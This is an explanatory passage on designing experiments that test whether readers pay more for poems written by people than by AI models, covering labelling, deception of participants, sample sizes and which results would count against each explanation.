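Williams found more weaknesses in the beer experiment that a reading experiment should avoid. Drinkers knew the ordinary beer as Budweiser or Samuel Adams and the other as "MIT brew". People who had not heard about the vinegar may have expected something special from the unfamiliar name, while those who had heard about it knew it was Budweiser with vinegar. Telling people early may have removed a pleasant expectation as well as creating an unpleasant one. For the same reason, a poem should not have a title or typeface that hints at its origin.

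The other weakness is that people who learn late may state a preference before they are told the difference. Many did so in a pilot for the lemonade experiment, so in the main experiment Williams kept the question secret until they had finished drinking. The diluted lemonade was the favourite of 50% of those who were told nothing, 53.8% of those told beforehand and 60% of those told afterwards. None of these differences was significant. This is weak evidence against the beer result, because the experiment had only 75 people and a thirsty jogger might well prefer diluted lemonade.

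To stop readers from skimming when they see an AI model's name, researchers could play a recording of the poem instead, so that everyone hears every word at the same pace. Listeners can still daydream, but a few questions about the poem would show whether those told that an AI wrote it remembered less.

Readers usually assume that a person wrote the text, so a group that sees no label, like the uninformed drinkers in the beer experiment, is not a neutral baseline. In an experiment with 618 people who watch short online videos, *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI label made a video seem to have taken less effort, while a "human-made" label did not change perceived effort.

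### What readers should pay for

All these groups need to spend real money, because a yes-or-no question like the one in *Struggle Premium* does not show how much more people would pay.

People who have just read a poem have little reason to pay to read it again. Abel and Johnson avoided this problem by selling the unread ending of a story, but readers can then infer the ending's quality from who they think wrote it. A printed copy of the poem is better because, like the haiku mugs in *Valuing AI Art*, it gives people a reason to pay for words they have already read.

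Buyers may also pay more for a person's poem to support the poet. One test is to compare poems by living poets with poems by dead ones, whom the sale cannot support. If readers offer extra for human authorship only when the poet is alive, they are probably thinking of the poet's livelihood or of a person they could one day meet. The dead poets should be obscure, so that buyers do not pay for fame, and their poems should not sound old-fashioned. A more exact test of the livelihood motive would keep the same living poet and tell only some buyers that the poet receives the money. Conlon and Schwardmann ran this kind of test with computer game designers and detected no difference.

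Adding a ghostwriter to the experiment can show whether readers want any human author or a particular one. Suppose the poem appears under a poet's name, and some buyers learn that the poet openly hired another person, who spent the same twenty hours writing it. In the example, buyers pay $5.00 if the poet wrote it and $4.00 if the words came from an AI model. If they pay $4.50 for the ghostwritten version, half of the $1.00 difference is for having a human author and half is for having the named poet's own words. The poet has to be open about hiring the ghostwriter, or buyers might pay less because they object to the deceit.

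This experiment should collect opinions of the poet and of the poem separately, because readers may think less of a poet without valuing the poem less. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports that people judged creative work by a person and an AI system about as highly as work by two people. But they thought worse of creators who had worked with AI, and believed those creators had put in less effort.

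### One poem at a time or two together

Most of these comparisons should show each reader one poem with one account of how it was written, because readers can't sensibly compare two identical poems credited to different authors. To show a reader two labels together, researchers need two different poems and have to swap the labels between readers, as in the experiment with Queneau's passages.

Showing works together can also create part of the difference it is meant to measure. In one experiment from *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023), 405 people judged two paintings one after the other. They rated the aesthetic qualities of the second painting, which was labeled human-made, higher when the first was labeled AI-made than when it was also labeled human-made. A repeat with 789 people, who rated creativity instead, gave the same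 result.

If readers valued human-written text more only when they saw it beside machine-written text, that would suggest that the added value depends on the comparison. The same readers might then pay nothing extra for human authorship in a shop that sold only human work.

### Keeping the labels true

The designs above seem to require lying to readers, because one poem cannot have four different origins. *Know Your Author* misled some readers about the author and told them the truth afterwards. This deception is minor when readers only give ratings, but more serious when they pay for a poem because they think a person wrote it. The researchers would then at least have to offer a refund. Readers who suspect a trick may also ignore the labels, which would make every effect look smaller.

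Researchers could avoid deceiving readers by commissioning many poems from people who really work in the ways described and matching the poems much as in the haiku auctions. The matching may miss some differences.

Another method avoids deceiving readers by telling them only how likely it is that a person wrote the text. Suppose researchers print a person's poem and an AI model's poem on cards. They fill a red box so that nine in ten cards carry the person's poem, and a blue box so that nine in ten carry the AI model's. Each reader draws a card and learns only the true mix in that box. Some readers will draw the person's poem from the red box, and others will draw it from the blue one. Both groups read the same words, but the first has good reason to think a person wrote them, and the second has good reason to think an AI model did.

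The chance of a human author differs by 80 percentage points between the boxes, so if human authorship is worth $1.00, the expected gap is about $0.80. The method needs many readers because few draw the rarer poem from either box. By a rough calculation, it needs a little over four times as many readers as an experiment that lies to them, for an equally precise estimate. It also works only if readers cannot guess the author from the wording.

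### How many readers this would take

The formula used for the art auctions, $d \approx 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$, gives the smallest difference that a given number of readers has an 80% chance of detecting. Turned round, it gives the number of readers needed. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommends memorising it as

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people per group. The 2.8 comes from two requirements. An estimate has to be about 2 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level, and for 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

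Detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 250 readers per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600. The label penalty in Raj and colleagues' first experiment was about 0.14, which would take about 800 readers per group to detect. *Know Your Author* had 77 readers under the human label and 83 under the AI label, so it had little chance of detecting a penalty of that size.

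It is harder to test whether the effect of effort is smaller with the blind rating than without it. Statisticians call such a difference between two effects an interaction. Each effect is estimated from only half of the readers, and the errors in both add up. Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that this doubles the standard error compared with that of a single effect measured on everyone. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many readers, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

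Suppose payments in the invented example have a standard deviation of $4.

| What the experiment has to detect | Size | Readers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship raises payments, without a rating | $1.00 | about 500 |
| Long effort raises payments, without a rating | $0.80 | 800 |
| The rating shrinks the effect of effort | $0.50 | about 8,200 |
| The rating shrinks the effect of authorship | $0.30 | about 22,800 |

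For comparison, Raj and colleagues recruited 27,491 people across 16 experiments. The timing test also measures an interaction, because it checks whether a label's effect depends on when readers see it. So does any test of whether effort matters more for human work than for AI work. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly warns that if a study of two groups needs 100 people, a study to show that some condition cuts the effect by 70% needs 800.

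A small experiment can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. If the blind rating were tried on 500 readers and showed a dramatic effect, the result would probably be an overestimate.

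An experiment needs still more people if some readers overlook the label. If 14% do, as in *Know Your Author*, and the label has no effect on them, the average effect shrinks to 86% of its true size and the required sample grows by about a third. Excluding those readers can leave groups that differ in more than the label, because one group may lose more people than another. In *Know Your Author*, 27% of those who saw J. Taylor's name above *Firefly Summer* could not recall the stated author, compared with 12% in the other groups. It is safer to make the label hard to miss and analyse everyone.

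Researchers can recover some precision by having each reader price several poems, because an average of ten prices varies less than a single price. They need more than one poem anyway, since a result for one poem may depend on something unusual about that poem.

### Which results would count against each explanation

The most informative comparison in the example is between a poem that a person wrote quickly and an AI text that someone spent hours choosing. Readers who pay only for effort should prefer the AI text, while those who pay only for human authorship should prefer the poem. In the example, the poem is ahead by $0.20 without the rating and by $0.40 with it, which would count against effort as the only explanation. If the AI text were ahead, that would count against human authorship as the only explanation.

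| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Readers use origin to guess at quality | The gaps stay the same when readers see a blind rating they trust |
| Readers value effort for its own sake | Long effort adds nothing once readers see that rating |
| Readers value human authorship for its own sake | At equal hours, and with the rating, the person's poem earns no more than the AI text |
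| The label changes the experience of reading | The gap is just as large when readers learn the author afterwards |
| Readers want to support writers | The human premium is the same when the poet is dead or receives none of the money |
| Readers want the named author's own words | An openly ghostwritten poem earns as much as the poet's own |

Several explanations can be true at once, so evidence for one need not count against another. In the example, the rating removes $0.50 of the value of effort, which supports the idea that readers infer quality from effort. The remaining $0.30 could reflect a direct liking for effort.

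Most of the results in the table are findings of no difference, which a small experiment easily produces whether or not the explanation is true. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how small a premium would be too small to matter. If they choose $0.20, the result would count against a direct value for human authorship only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the premium were below $0.20. If payments have a standard deviation of $4 and the estimated premium is exactly zero, the experiment would need about 6,100 readers who have all seen the blind rating.
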